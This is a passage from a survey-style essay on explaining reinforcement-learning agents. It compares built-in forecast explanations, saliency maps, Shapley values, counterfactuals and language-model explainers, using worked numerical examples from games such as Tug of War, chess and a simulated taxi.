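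Measuring the slopes at only one end would give the wrong answer. At A, the slopes are 2 and 3, which gives 4 − 6 = −2 and makes B look better. At B, they are 4 and 1, which gives 8 − 2 = 6, three times the true gap.

The weights apply only to the pair of actions being compared. If A were compared with an action with forecasts (1, 2), x₂ would stay at 2 throughout, and the weight of x₁ would be 2 instead of 3. A weight from one explanation therefore doesn't show how much a feature affects the agent's choices in general.

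The straight line is only one possible path. Changing x₁ first and then x₂ would give contributions of +8 and −6, which also add up to 2, so soundness alone does not determine how much credit each forecast gets. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues approximate the average slope with 30 steps, so the sum comes very close to the gap but may not match it exactly.

The minimal sufficient explanation can also be built from contributions instead of reward differences. In the example, x₁ is enough on its own because its contribution of +6 exceeds 4. But if C is curved, the +6 depends partly on how x₂ changes along the line, and a reader shown only x₁ can't see that.

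### How well the agents played

An agent that must base every decision on a few named forecasts might play worse than one without that restriction. Lin and colleagues tested this in three games, training each kind of agent from scratch ten times.

Two of the three games, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, are standard control tasks. In Lunar Lander, a craft must land in a target area. Lin and colleagues built the third game, Tug of War, with the StarCraft II engine. Each player has a base in a top lane and another in a bottom lane. Before each 30-second wave, a player picks a lane and buys buildings there. The buildings produce three types of soldiers, which beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. Destroying either enemy base wins the game. If all the bases survive 40 waves, the player with the weakest base loses. A player may have thousands of possible purchases, and the agent's only reward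 is 1 at the end of the game if it wins.

One Tug of War agent had 17 features. Twelve of them measured the damage to each of the four bases by each type of soldier, four recorded which base was weakest at the end, and one recorded whether the game lasted 40 waves. A second agent had 131 features, including income, surviving soldiers in each part of the map, and the damage each type of soldier did to each other type.

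For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained two agents without forecasts. One, a plain DQN agent, fed the game's raw description directly into the combining network. The other, DQN-full, had the same two networks as the ESP agent but no features, so nothing constrained what the numbers passed between the networks represented.

In Lunar Lander and Cart Pole, the agents' final performance was statistically indistinguishable, and all of them needed about the same amount of experience. In Tug of War, the ESP agents did as well as the others or better. With 17 features, the ESP agent consistently reached a win rate of nearly 100%, and its training was more stable than that of the 131-feature version or the DQN agents. DQN-full consistently failed to learn when only 17 numbers passed between its networks, and with 131 it learned more slowly than the ESP agent.

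Lin and colleagues suspect that a bottleneck of 17 numbers was too narrow for DQN-full. But the ESP agent played almost perfectly with a bottleneck of the same width, so width can't be the full explanation. The forecasts probably helped by giving the ESP agent something to learn from after every wave, while the reward provided no information until the end.

The features also helped the ESP agent a good deal. Two of the 17 forecasts are the chances that each enemy base will be the weakest at the end. Their sum is very nearly the chance of winning, which is what the Q-value should be. The result shows that forecasts don't have to reduce performance when the designer knows what decides the game, but it is weaker evidence for tasks where nobody knows that. The win rate is also against the one opponent the agent trained with, and Lin and colleagues show the agent losing to opponents it had not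 trained against.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Lin and colleagues checked the forecasts by running each agent's policy many times from a set of test states, trying every possible first action, and comparing the results with the agent's forecasts. The mean squared error was small by the end of training in all three games. In Lunar Lander and Tug of War it fell steadily. In Cart Pole it started low, because an untrained agent drops the pole almost at once and so its future is easy to predict, then rose sharply before falling.

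Forecasts with a small average error can still be far off in individual cases. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* reports both the average and the largest errors for a different forecasting method, tested on a simulated taxi. The method predicted the chance that the taxi would be making an ordinary move at a given future step. After actions the policy rejected, the mean squared error was about 0.0006, equivalent to a typical error of two or three percentage points. The largest error, averaged over ten runs, was 78 points for these actions and 28 points for actions the policy chose. Contrastive explanations always involve a rejected action, so they may depend on the least reliable forecasts.

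Some errors are visible without any simulation. The 131-feature agent sometimes predicted a negative number of surviving soldiers. Lin and colleagues suggest changing the network's output so that it can't go below zero, which would prevent negative predictions but not necessarily make them accurate. Two later papers, *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) and *Beyond Value* (2022), look systematically for impossible predictions in Tug of War agents that plan with a tree of predicted game states. In one lost game described in *Beyond Value*, the agent predicted that it would have a type of soldier that none of its buildings could produce. At the agent's last decision in that game, developers counted 611 flaws among 3,680 predicted states.

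If a separate program makes a wrong forecast when explaining an agent, the explanation is misleading but the agent's behavior doesn't change. In an ESP agent, the same error feeds into the Q-value, so the explanation faithfully reports the agent's reason even though the reason is bad, as with the HRA agent at the wall.

### Who chooses the features

Hand-chosen features are the most contested part of the model. Deep learning became popular partly because networks can find their own features, and Lin and colleagues concede that supplying them by hand "can be controversial". They argue that without meaningful features, an explanation must rely on pictures such as saliency maps, which people have to interpret for themselves and which may not correspond to any human concept. They also argue that many applications already have suitable features, and that experts can often supply the rest with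 reasonable effort.

Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, object that choosing concepts by hand takes expertise and time, becomes unmanageable as the number of candidates grows, and does not guarantee that the agent will perform well. They study agents that base their decisions on yes-or-no concepts about the present state, such as whether a paddle is right of centre, but the objection applies equally to features for forecasts.

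They instead have a program select the concepts. A concept is relevant if, without it, the agent would confuse states that call for different actions. In a small example, an agent moves around a ring of four positions and earns a point in positions 1 and 3. With the concept "even-numbered", the agent can tell when to stay and when to move, and it earns 9.5. With the concept "divisible by three", it can identify position 3 but can't distinguish position 1 from the two positions that earn nothing. It therefore moves away from position 1 when it should stay, and earns 9.1.

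The program takes Q-values from an existing policy and measures how much they differ between each pair of states. It selects a limited number of concepts so that the states they fail to separate have Q-values as close as possible. This criterion resembles Bellman sufficiency, which Lin and colleagues had to assume. Raman and colleagues found that the program recovered hand-curated sets of concepts and that the resulting agents performed as well or better.

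The method's performance guarantee is loose. If the Q-values of states with the same concepts differ by at most ε, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² compared with the best policy. At γ = 0.99 that is 20,000ε, so a difference of 0.01 allows a loss of 200. The program also needs a list of candidate concepts from people or a language model. Language models may make these lists easier to produce, as *TalkToAgent* does for reward parts, but somebody still has to decide whether the candidates mean anything to readers of the explanations.

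Researchers have seldom checked that with readers. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a dissertation that uses concept bottlenecks, notes that researchers make grand claims about how interpretable such models are but rarely test them in human studies. It also questions the usual assumption that concepts are simple things an observer can perceive. Lin and colleagues did not run a user study either, but listed one as future work.

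### What later work kept and what it dropped

Some later researchers have also built explanations into the agent itself. *Explainability via Causal Self-Talk* trains an agent in a simulated 3D world to build a causal model of itself by communicating with itself across time. People can also use this model to control the agent. *Prism* (2026) adds a concept bottleneck to agents that play the board game Go and, like Lin and colleagues, finds no measurable loss of performance.

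*Prism* also tests which concepts matter by replacing the moves that a concept leads to with random legal ones. Doing this for one concept, active in about 15% of positions, cut the win rate against a standard Go program from 100% to 51.8%. For 60 others, the drop was under five percentage points. An agent with dozens of concepts in its bottleneck may depend heavily on very few of them.

Other researchers have kept the forecasts but computed them outside the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* builds on GVFs but forecasts each future step separately, because a discounted sum hides when things happen. At a discount factor of 0.99, a taxi certain to pick up its passenger at step 20 has a pickup forecast of 0.82. So does a taxi with an 85% chance of doing it at step 4 and no chance later. Step-by-step forecasts show the difference. In simulation, a taxi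 with 10 units of fuel was likely to reach its passenger in four or five steps, while one with 9 units would probably refuel first, delaying the pickup to step 18 or later.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that trains extra models, called influence predictors, to learn how strongly each source of reward affects the states an agent expects to pass through. The method works with any agent or learning algorithm and needs little structured input, whereas the designer of an ESP agent must first choose the features and then train the agent around them. However, the agent does not use the influence predictors when it chooses, and Lin and colleagues set out to avoid this separation between explanation and decision.

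## The case for explaining a trained agent from outside: saliency, Shapley values and counterfactuals

A designer has to change the agent before it learns to use reward decomposition or the ESP model, so neither method works on an agent that is already trained. A second group of researchers studies a trained agent as it is, by looking at how its output changes with its input.

Explaining a trained agent from outside doesn't affect how well it plays, because the agent isn't altered. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that replacing an opaque model with a more readable one often limits what it can represent, and that the most useful agents will probably need large neural networks. Lin and colleagues' ESP agents lost no performance in three games, but their features were chosen to suit those games. Explaining from outside mostly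 avoids the need to choose features. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, consider hand-made features impractical for agents that learn directly from pixels.

The same method can also explain very different agents. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) used one method for both neural networks that play Atari games and Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead using a scoring rule. The method needs only the agent's Q-values.

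Anyone who can run the agent can also check the results with interventions, for example by removing an enemy that supposedly made it shoot.

### How to make a saliency map

The cheapest way to make a saliency map uses the gradient. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, explain that, close to the current screen s₀, the Q-value is roughly a weighted sum of the pixels:

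Q(s, a) ≈ w · s + b, where w = ∂Q(s, a)/∂s at s₀

The weights in w form the map. But a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to pixels, including many that could never happen in the game. In Ms. Pac-Man, Iyer and colleagues saw a vague region of interest in the gradient map but could not tell which objects in it mattered.

Greydanus and colleagues blur the image instead. For each location (i, j), they mix the frame I with a blurred copy A:

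I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask M is strongest at (i, j) and fades with distance, so only the area around (i, j) becomes blurred. If the ball is there, the agent becomes less certain of the ball's position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges that the network might react to.

They then run the agent on both frames and compare its raw scores for the actions, π_u, which the network would next convert into probabilities:

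S(i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I) − π_u(I′)‖²

If the scores for three actions change from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 1 and 2, the saliency is ½ × (1² + 0² + 2²) = 2.5. Repeating this calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction produces one map. A second map applies the same formula to the agent's estimate of its future reward instead of the action scores.

To test the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert program in three Atari games. For some agents, pixels at the top of the screen encoded the expert's most likely move. For a control group, those pixels were random. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The hint pixels were a shortcut, a feature that correlates with success in training but is not what the task is about. This is good evidence that the maps can expose a shortcut, because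 the researchers knew in advance which agents had one. In ordinary games, nobody knows beforehand whether an agent relies on a shortcut. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) tests what people infer from saliency maps by changing the games.

Iyer and colleagues mask whole objects. A program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures, paints over it in the background colour, and subtracts the new Q-value from the old:

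w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

A positive result marks an object that raises the Q-value, such as food, and a negative one marks an object that lowers it, such as a ghost. The blur method loses this distinction because it squares the differences. However, object masking requires somebody to supply the pictures, which brings back a little of the hand-made knowledge that this approach is meant to avoid.

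Some agents have an attention mechanism, which gives each part of the image a weight and passes on mostly the heavily weighted parts. Researchers can display these weights as a map without further computation, as Mott and colleagues did in 2019 to identify the relevant parts of a game. But the designer has to build the mechanism in before training, and a weight shows how much information from a region gets through, not how the rest of the network uses it.

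### Keeping only what bears on the chosen move

Removing something from the input can change an agent's output in ways that have little to do with the action it chose. In a chess example from Puri and colleagues, Stockfish moves a bishop to attack Black's rook and queen at once. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the move, but both earlier methods highlight it because removing it changes the value of the whole position. Greydanus and colleagues' method also highlights a black pawn whose removal would make a different move more attractive.

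Puri and colleagues' method, SARFA, looks for features that are specific and relevant to the chosen move, â. To measure specificity, it converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

It then removes a feature to get a new state s′ and calculates how much the chosen move's share falls: Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â). If every move loses the same amount of value, the shares stay the same and Δp is zero.

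To measure relevance, SARFA works out shares among the other moves only. It compares them before and after the removal using the KL divergence, D, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they match. It turns this into a similarity score, K = 1/(1 + D), and combines the two results:

Saliency = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This average, called the harmonic mean, is low if either number is low. Suppose three moves have Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and the agent picks the first:

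| Piece removed | New Q-values | Δp | K | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Black pawn | 2, 1, 3 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SARFA removes the queen from the map, as intended. It also lowers the pawn's score by design, because the pawn mainly affects a different move. But without the pawn, the agent would have chosen the third move, so the pawn explains why it chose the first move instead. SARFA is better suited to finding what supports a move than to explaining why the agent preferred it to another. Its scores also depend on the scale of the Q-values. Multiplying every Q-value by 100 would change the map but none of the agent's choices.

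Puri and colleagues gave 40 fairly strong chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps. Players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with a SARFA map, which also cut their average time from 78 seconds to 67. They solved only 41% with maps made by Greydanus and colleagues' method and 25% with maps made by Iyer and colleagues' method. In the text, Puri and colleagues describe Iyer's method as marginally better than no map, which contradicts their own figures.

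The experiment shows that SARFA maps make good hints, but it is weaker evidence that they are faithful. A map of the pieces a chess teacher would point to should help just as much, regardless of what Stockfish computed. A second test has the same limitation. Three experts marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles, and SARFA ranked a marked piece above an unmarked one about 92% of the time. This measures agreement with people, so it is closer to a test of plausibility than of faithfulness.

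Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can't highlight an empty square, because there is no piece to remove. SARFA also removes pieces one at a time. If two knights protect the bishop and either would be enough, removing one may change nothing, so both could score zero.

### Shapley values, and the question of what to divide

Shapley values, an idea from game theory, address this problem by considering features in every combination. Suppose three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament, and passing a law requires a majority. If the parties agree to support the law one after another, the second to agree always creates the majority. Each party comes second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though one has only two seats.

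For an agent, the parties sharing the credit are features of the state, such as its coordinates or the squares of a board. Shapley proved that only one way of dividing credit meets certain fairness conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. But the proof does not determine which total to divide. Several earlier researchers divided the output of the agent's value function, its estimate of future reward. Beechey and colleagues argue that dividing this output explains neither the agent's behaviour nor its performance.

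Their example is a grid with two rows of two squares and a goal beyond the top row. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. Going north is best everywhere, and the Q-value of that move is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the top row. Someone who doesn't know where the agent is would predict the average, 8.5. Learning that it is in the bottom row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not they already know the column. The row therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5 and the column gets zero. But the agent goes north in every square, so knowing the row changes neither its move nor its reward.

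The calculation doesn't correctly explain performance because it assumes the agent acts the same way when information is missing. It can also miss real reasons. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays perfectly always draws, so its value function is zero everywhere and every square gets a Shapley value of zero, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block.

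### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) distinguishes three things a person might want explained. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes an action. The outcome is the reward it goes on to earn. A prediction is the agent's or an observer's estimate of that reward.

They illustrate these with a self-driving car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, though turning left would be just as short. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and a wrong turn ends the trip. Each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. The sign's arrow and distance get equal Shapley values in every case:

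| | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 each | 0 | −0.25 each |
| Second junction | +0.25 each | +2.5 each | +0.25 each |

To explain behaviour, Beechey and colleagues assume that a car missing some information acts as it does on average in the states that match what it can see. If it can't see the sign, it turns right half the time. Either the arrow or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the two share the remaining 0.5.

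To explain the outcome, they hide information at one junction only and let the car drive normally elsewhere. At the first junction, this does not lower the expected reward because both routes are equally good. At the second, the car goes the wrong way half the time, so its expected reward falls from 9 to 4, and they divide the difference of 5 between the two features.

For the prediction, the car is worth 8 points at the first junction and 9 at the second, compared with an average of 8.5. A feature can therefore determine the agent's action without affecting its performance, as the arrow does at the first junction.

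In the behaviour column, the distance gets half the credit because it reveals which way the arrow points, even though Beechey and colleagues describe the car as following the arrows and not using the distances. This is a problem for anyone who wants a faithful reason. Filling in hidden features at random, independently of the visible ones, would give the arrow +0.5 and the distance zero, but it would also require the car's response to signs that don't exist, such as one that points right and gives 2 miles. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first method because responses to impossible states are hard to interpret, and because neural networks tend to use every input at least a little. That method measures how informative a feature is about the agent's action, which may differ from how much the agent relies on it.

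### Shapley values for larger agents

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows. With 36 features, there are about 69 billion combinations, and each requires an average over the states the agent visits. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values.

The first network takes states with some features hidden and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same when features are hidden, so its best prediction is the average of the agent's probabilities across those states, which the Shapley calculation requires. A second network learns to produce the Shapley values for all the features at once. A final correction spreads any remaining error equally among the features, so the values add up to the right total even if the individual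 values are wrong.

Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a small version with eight features and 53 states, they could calculate the exact answers, and the method's mean squared error against them fell below 0.01. They could also skip the first network by using one randomly chosen matching state instead of the average, which halved the training time.

In a version with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, both networks settled after roughly a million updates. Settling doesn't show that they were right, because nobody could calculate the exact values, and the second network learns to explain the first network's approximations. In one example, the recent guesses that narrowed down the code got most of the credit and unused rows got almost none, which looks sensible but is a much weaker check than the one in the small game.

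### The smallest change that alters the action

A counterfactual state is a slightly changed situation in which the agent would act differently. Olson, Khanna and colleagues give an example from Space Invaders in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). The agent moves left and shoots, but it would move right if one enemy disappeared from the image.

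Their method draws such images with neural networks. An encoder network compresses the game image, and training penalizes it if another network can predict the agent's action probabilities from the compressed version. A generator network learns to redraw the image from the compressed version and those probabilities. To make a counterfactual, the method shifts the agent's internal representation of the image until the desired action becomes likely. The generator then draws an image to match the new action probabilities. This requires access to the agent's internals, so querying the agent is not enough.

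The generator learns what the screen usually looks like when the agent favours a certain action, so it may change things that accompany the action but don't affect it. Running the agent on the new image shows whether the action changes, but not which alteration caused the change.

Image quality is another weakness. Saulières shows an image from Olson and colleagues' method that is supposed to show when the agent would move Ms. Pac-Man left, but she has disappeared from it. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a later method that changes the agent's decision more reliably while altering less of the image. The method treats the agent as a black box and worked with agents trained by three learning algorithms. Even so, Saulières's survey found only five methods that produce counterfactual states, and *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers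 have applied counterfactuals for agents only in simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

### Robustness regions and the claim of perfect fidelity

When a state has only a few named variables, a program can search for the smallest change instead of drawing it. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for a simulated taxi, whose state is its row, its column, the passenger's location and the destination. Moving the taxi one square counts as a change of 1, and so does switching the passenger's location or the destination to any other value.

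The program, also called STACHE, first finds the agent's action in the original state. It then checks every state one step away and continues outwards only from those where the action stays the same. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. For large problems, a shorter version of the search stops once it has found all the minimal counterfactuals.

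A fully trained taxi agent at the passenger's location chose to pick the passenger up. The robustness region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In another state, where the agent was driving south towards a passenger, the region contained 125 of the game's 500 states. A half-trained agent in the same state drove north, the wrong way, and its region contained only the original state.

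Elashkin and Grumberg interpret the half-trained agent's tiny region as a sign of confusion and the region of three states as a sign of precision. The sizes alone can't support this distinction. A reader must already know that picking up a passenger should depend on the exact location and that driving south should not.

Elashkin and Grumberg also claim "100% fidelity to the agent's actual logic". The claim is justified for actions, because STACHE records the actions the agent itself takes, whereas many methods approximate the agent with a simpler model that may disagree with it. They also prove that the shorter search finds every minimal counterfactual and nothing else.

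But the search doesn't show how the network arrives at those answers. Suppose one taxi agent has memorized an action for each of the 500 states, and another works out the direction of the passenger. If they choose the same action in every state, STACHE gives them identical explanations. These explanations are faithful to the agents' behaviour, but Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a faithful explanation concerns the process behind the decision.

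The search can also miss a reason if removing it alone wouldn't change the action. The agent described earlier would still go east without the gold, so the state without gold would be inside the robustness region, and gold would appear not to matter.

The results also depend on the user's choice of variables. If the taxi's position were a single label instead of a row and a column, a jump across the map would count as one step. And the search may include states that could never arise in play.

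### Different questions, different answers

Researchers who explain agents from outside concede that no single method is enough. Greydanus and colleagues write that researchers will need many techniques to satisfy users. Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values "do not reveal causal mechanisms or the internal reasoning" behind an agent's choices.

The methods can appear to contradict each other even when all of them are correct. Elashkin and Grumberg found that a taxi agent on its way to collect a passenger would usually keep driving south if the destination changed, which suggests that the destination is irrelevant. In a similar situation, Beechey and colleagues found that the destination had a negative Shapley value for the outcome, because an agent that knew the destination but not the passenger's location would tend to drive to the destination too early. The first result concerns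 changing the destination when the agent can see everything, while the second concerns revealing it when other information may be missing. A reader who confused the two questions could easily and wrongly conclude that the agent in play is driving towards the wrong place. A language model that puts these results into words could make the same mistake.

Even experts can find a convincing explanation for a wrong result. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why the taxi's row contributed more to the agent's performance than its column did. They wrote that an agent that knew the column but not the row could attempt a pickup in the wrong place. In 2025 they reported that they had accidentally swapped the values for the row and the column.

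## The case for explanations that suit the listener: rationales and language-model explainers

A Shapley value or a saliency map can be correct and still mean nothing to the person who asked for an explanation. Some researchers therefore treat explanation as communication, which succeeds if it answers the listener's question in terms the listener already uses.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, criticize much of the field for paying little attention to the people who will use its explanations. They adopt a definition from Halpern and Pearl's theory of causation, in which an explanation consists of the causes the listener doesn't already know. The right explanation then depends on the listener, so someone who knows that barracks produce soldiers in StarCraft needs a shorter one than a newcomer.

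The agent may also lack the listener's concepts. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that must cross a grid without being caught by a monster. The agent has only coordinates and numerical rewards, and no concept of an "evil actor" trying to stop it. Somebody has to add such concepts to the explanation, and they may not match what drives the agent.

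### Rationales in a player's voice

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a neural network to explain moves in Frogger as a human player would. In this arcade game, a frog crosses a road and then a river, jumping from log to log. Sixty people played a version that paused for ten seconds after each move while they explained it aloud. Software transcribed their explanations, and the players could correct the transcripts. This produced more than 2,000 moves paired with explanations.

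Like a translation program, the network turns a string of symbols into a sentence. The symbols represent the objects on the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives. For one move to the right, the network generated the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front, so the frog needed to go right to avoid them.

Ehsan and colleagues call these sentences rationales and acknowledge that they don't necessarily reveal how the agent decided. They argue that people communicate well by giving plausible motives for their actions, even when those motives don't correspond to anything they can consciously access in their own brains. Rationales are quick to produce and need no expertise to understand. Where accuracy matters more, Ehsan and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of explanation.

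The network that generates the rationales receives the situation and the move but not the agent's Q-values, so two agents that make the same move in the same situation for different reasons get the same rationale. The main rating study didn't involve an agent, since human players made the moves. Its 128 participants rated the generated rationales well above random ones from the collection and below the best human ones. This is good evidence that the rationales are plausible, which is what the study was designed to test.

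A second study shows how a preference for plausible explanations can work against faithfulness. One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 grid around the frog, which is all a simple Q-learning agent needs to play well, and another received the whole board. Of the people who compared the two versions' rationales, 48 said the whole-board rationales gave them more confidence in the agent, and 15 chose the others. But if the agent sees only the 7 × 7 grid, the whole-board rationales can cite a log that the agent couldn't have seen.

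*Rationalization* (2017) describes an earlier version of the method that had less human speech to learn from. A grammar written from recordings of 12 players generated artificial sentences to train it. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that people found that version's rationales satisfactory too.

### Consequences in familiar terms

Van der Waa and colleagues let the listener propose a different plan. In their grid, someone might ask why the agent goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The program first works out how the agent would behave if it favoured the listener's plan:

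Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Here Q_t is the agent's own Q-value and Q_I is a bonus for the actions the listener asked about. If the agent's Q-values are 10 for Up and 7 for Right, a bonus of slightly more than 3 for Right makes it go right. The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the current state, in proportion to exp(−(d/σ)²). At a distance of σ, 37% of the bonus is left, and at 3σ almost none is, so the agent gradually returns to following its own Q-values. The result is the agent's version of the listener's plan, which departs from that plan wherever another action's Q-value is high enough to outweigh the bonus.

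A model of the environment then simulates both plans for a set number of steps. Separate classifiers translate the simulated states and actions into descriptions such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap". Finally, a template turns the differences into a sentence, such as one explaining that the agent's route passes through the forest but avoids the monster, while the listener's route does the opposite. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to those of a single action.

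The agent's Q-values shape both simulated routes, so these explanations depend on the agent much more than Frogger rationales do. However, the agent never used the simulated consequences to choose an action, so Lin and colleagues say such explanations are not sound. The items in a list of forests and monsters also can't be added up to give the difference between two Q-values.

One reply is that the listener may be asking about consequences rather than the agent's computation: "What will happen if you go this way instead of that way?" An accurate simulation answers that question however the agent made its choice. If the agent is well trained, the consequences can also indicate the reason for its choice. Its Q-values are good forecasts of reward in that case, so the rewards on the two routes should differ by about as much as the Q-values do.

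This reply is weakest for a badly trained agent, whose reasons people may most want to know. A simulation of the HRA agent in Cliffworld would show it stuck at the wall, but not that it stayed there because it expected gold it would never get.

Even with a well-trained agent, a simulation can leave out the real reason for a decision. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the simulation follow the most probable result of each action. In the version of Cliffworld where moves sometimes slip, the most probable route south collects gold and treasure, just as the eastern route does. The agent prefers East because it might fall on the way south, but the explanation would only show it collecting the same things on both routes. They also mention a fuller alternative that keeps all the possible routes with their probabilities, which would include the fall.

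### Causes and the actions they make possible

Madumal and colleagues argue that people understand events through cause and effect, so an explanation should trace a causal chain from the action to the goal. They tested this in a simplified StarCraft II game with four actions and nine state variables. A designer draws a graph of which variables affect which. For example, the graph shows that more supply depots and barracks let the agent have more soldiers, who can destroy more enemy units and buildings. A program then uses regression on the agent's recorded experience to estimate how strong each effect is.

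To explain an action, the program follows the graph from the action to the goal and keeps only the first and last links. For a "why not" question, it also estimates the conditions under which the other action would be best. In one example, an agent with one supply depot built another, and a listener asked why it didn't build barracks. The program estimated that barracks would have been better if the agent had already had three depots. It answered that building a depot was more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

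The learned equations predicted up to 95% of the agent's actions in StarCraft, but only about 57% in a task where a robot learns to walk. To make these predictions, Madumal and colleagues assumed that the agent tries to follow the best policy and takes whichever action would do most to correct its situation. A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), points out that the equations describe the environment and not the agent's policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it.

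The follow-up tries to fix this by training a small decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks, and the explanation cites the variables tested. The tree matched 97% of the agent's actions in StarCraft but only 73% in Lunar Lander, so an explanation in Lunar Lander could often describe a choice the agent would not make.

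The explanations also include a later action that the current one makes possible. This idea came from 240 explanations that people wrote after watching StarCraft agents. References to future actions were the third most common element in them. A recurrent neural network, a type suited to sequences, predicts the later action from the agent's past play. The program can then generate the explanation that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that doing so will enable it to attack.

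Before giving the answer, the program removes any variable that isn't on the designer's causal chain for the action. In one example, the tree chose a supply depot because the agent had four units and one barracks. The program dropped the barracks because the designer's graph has no path from supply depots to the goal through barracks. This makes the answer easier to follow, but if the agent's choice was driven by a shortcut with no causal bearing on the task, the filter will hide it.

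### Language models as explainers

A language model can answer questions in almost any wording, without templates or hand-drawn graphs. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) describes using a language model to summarize an agent's whole policy from records of its play. The system writes several summaries and combines them to reduce random variation. Users strongly preferred these summaries to demonstrations of the agent's behaviour, and the summaries agreed closely with experts' analyses. But Admoni warns that as explanations become more abstract and fluent, it gets harder to tell whether they reflect what the agent does.

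Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, make this easier to check by turning the text into rules that can play the game. Their language model only translates a question such as "When will you uptilt?" into a database query. A separate program then groups the states in which the agent took that action and uses a template to describe the most common conditions. Terra and colleagues also tried having language models write these descriptions, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

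Each condition then becomes a rule for choosing an action. If the agent took different actions under the same condition, priority goes to the one it took most often. If no rule covers a state, the action comes from the rule with the most similar condition. Terra and colleagues score the rules on how often they match the agent's recorded actions and on how much reward they earn when used in place of the agent.

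In Mountain Car, where a weak engine must rock a car up a hill, the best rules matched about 94% of the agent's actions, and following them got the car to the top in some games. In Cart Pole, rules with two levels per variable matched about 73% of actions on average and performed badly, because a few mistakes at critical moments are enough to drop the pole.

Rules that match more of an agent's actions can also earn less reward. In a simulated phone network, where agents tilt antennas to improve coverage and signal quality, the original agent earned an average reward of 0.554 per step. Rules that matched 70% of its actions earned 0.544, while rules that matched 80% earned 0.505. The rules that work better when followed can therefore be the less accurate description of the agent. Even a perfect match would show only which conditions went along with an action, and Terra and colleagues do not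 change those conditions to test whether they cause it.

When a language model writes the whole explanation, it may draw on what it has read about a well-known game instead of the evidence it is given. In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues asked three models to explain why agents had failed. For 44 failures in Lunar Lander, they gave the models the last part of each flight as a list of states, actions and rewards. They then removed every mention of the game's name and reversed the order of the numbers describing each state.

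With the game disguised, explanations from GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 became more concise and at least as helpful, but less often correct. Those from DeepSeek-R1 improved on every measure. This fits the idea that the first two models relied partly on memory, while DeepSeek-R1 relied more on the record. But knowing the game can also help a model interpret the numbers, so a drop in correctness doesn't prove that the original explanations were recited from memory. The disguise was light, and GPT-5 scored all the explanations, including its own. One researcher reviewed its scores and found them mostly reliable.

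Even a correct answer in this test may not explain why the agent acted as it did. The models saw only the flight record, not the agent's network. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues asked what went wrong in the flight, such as too much speed or tilt, not what made the agent fire the wrong engine.

### Checking each claim against the agent

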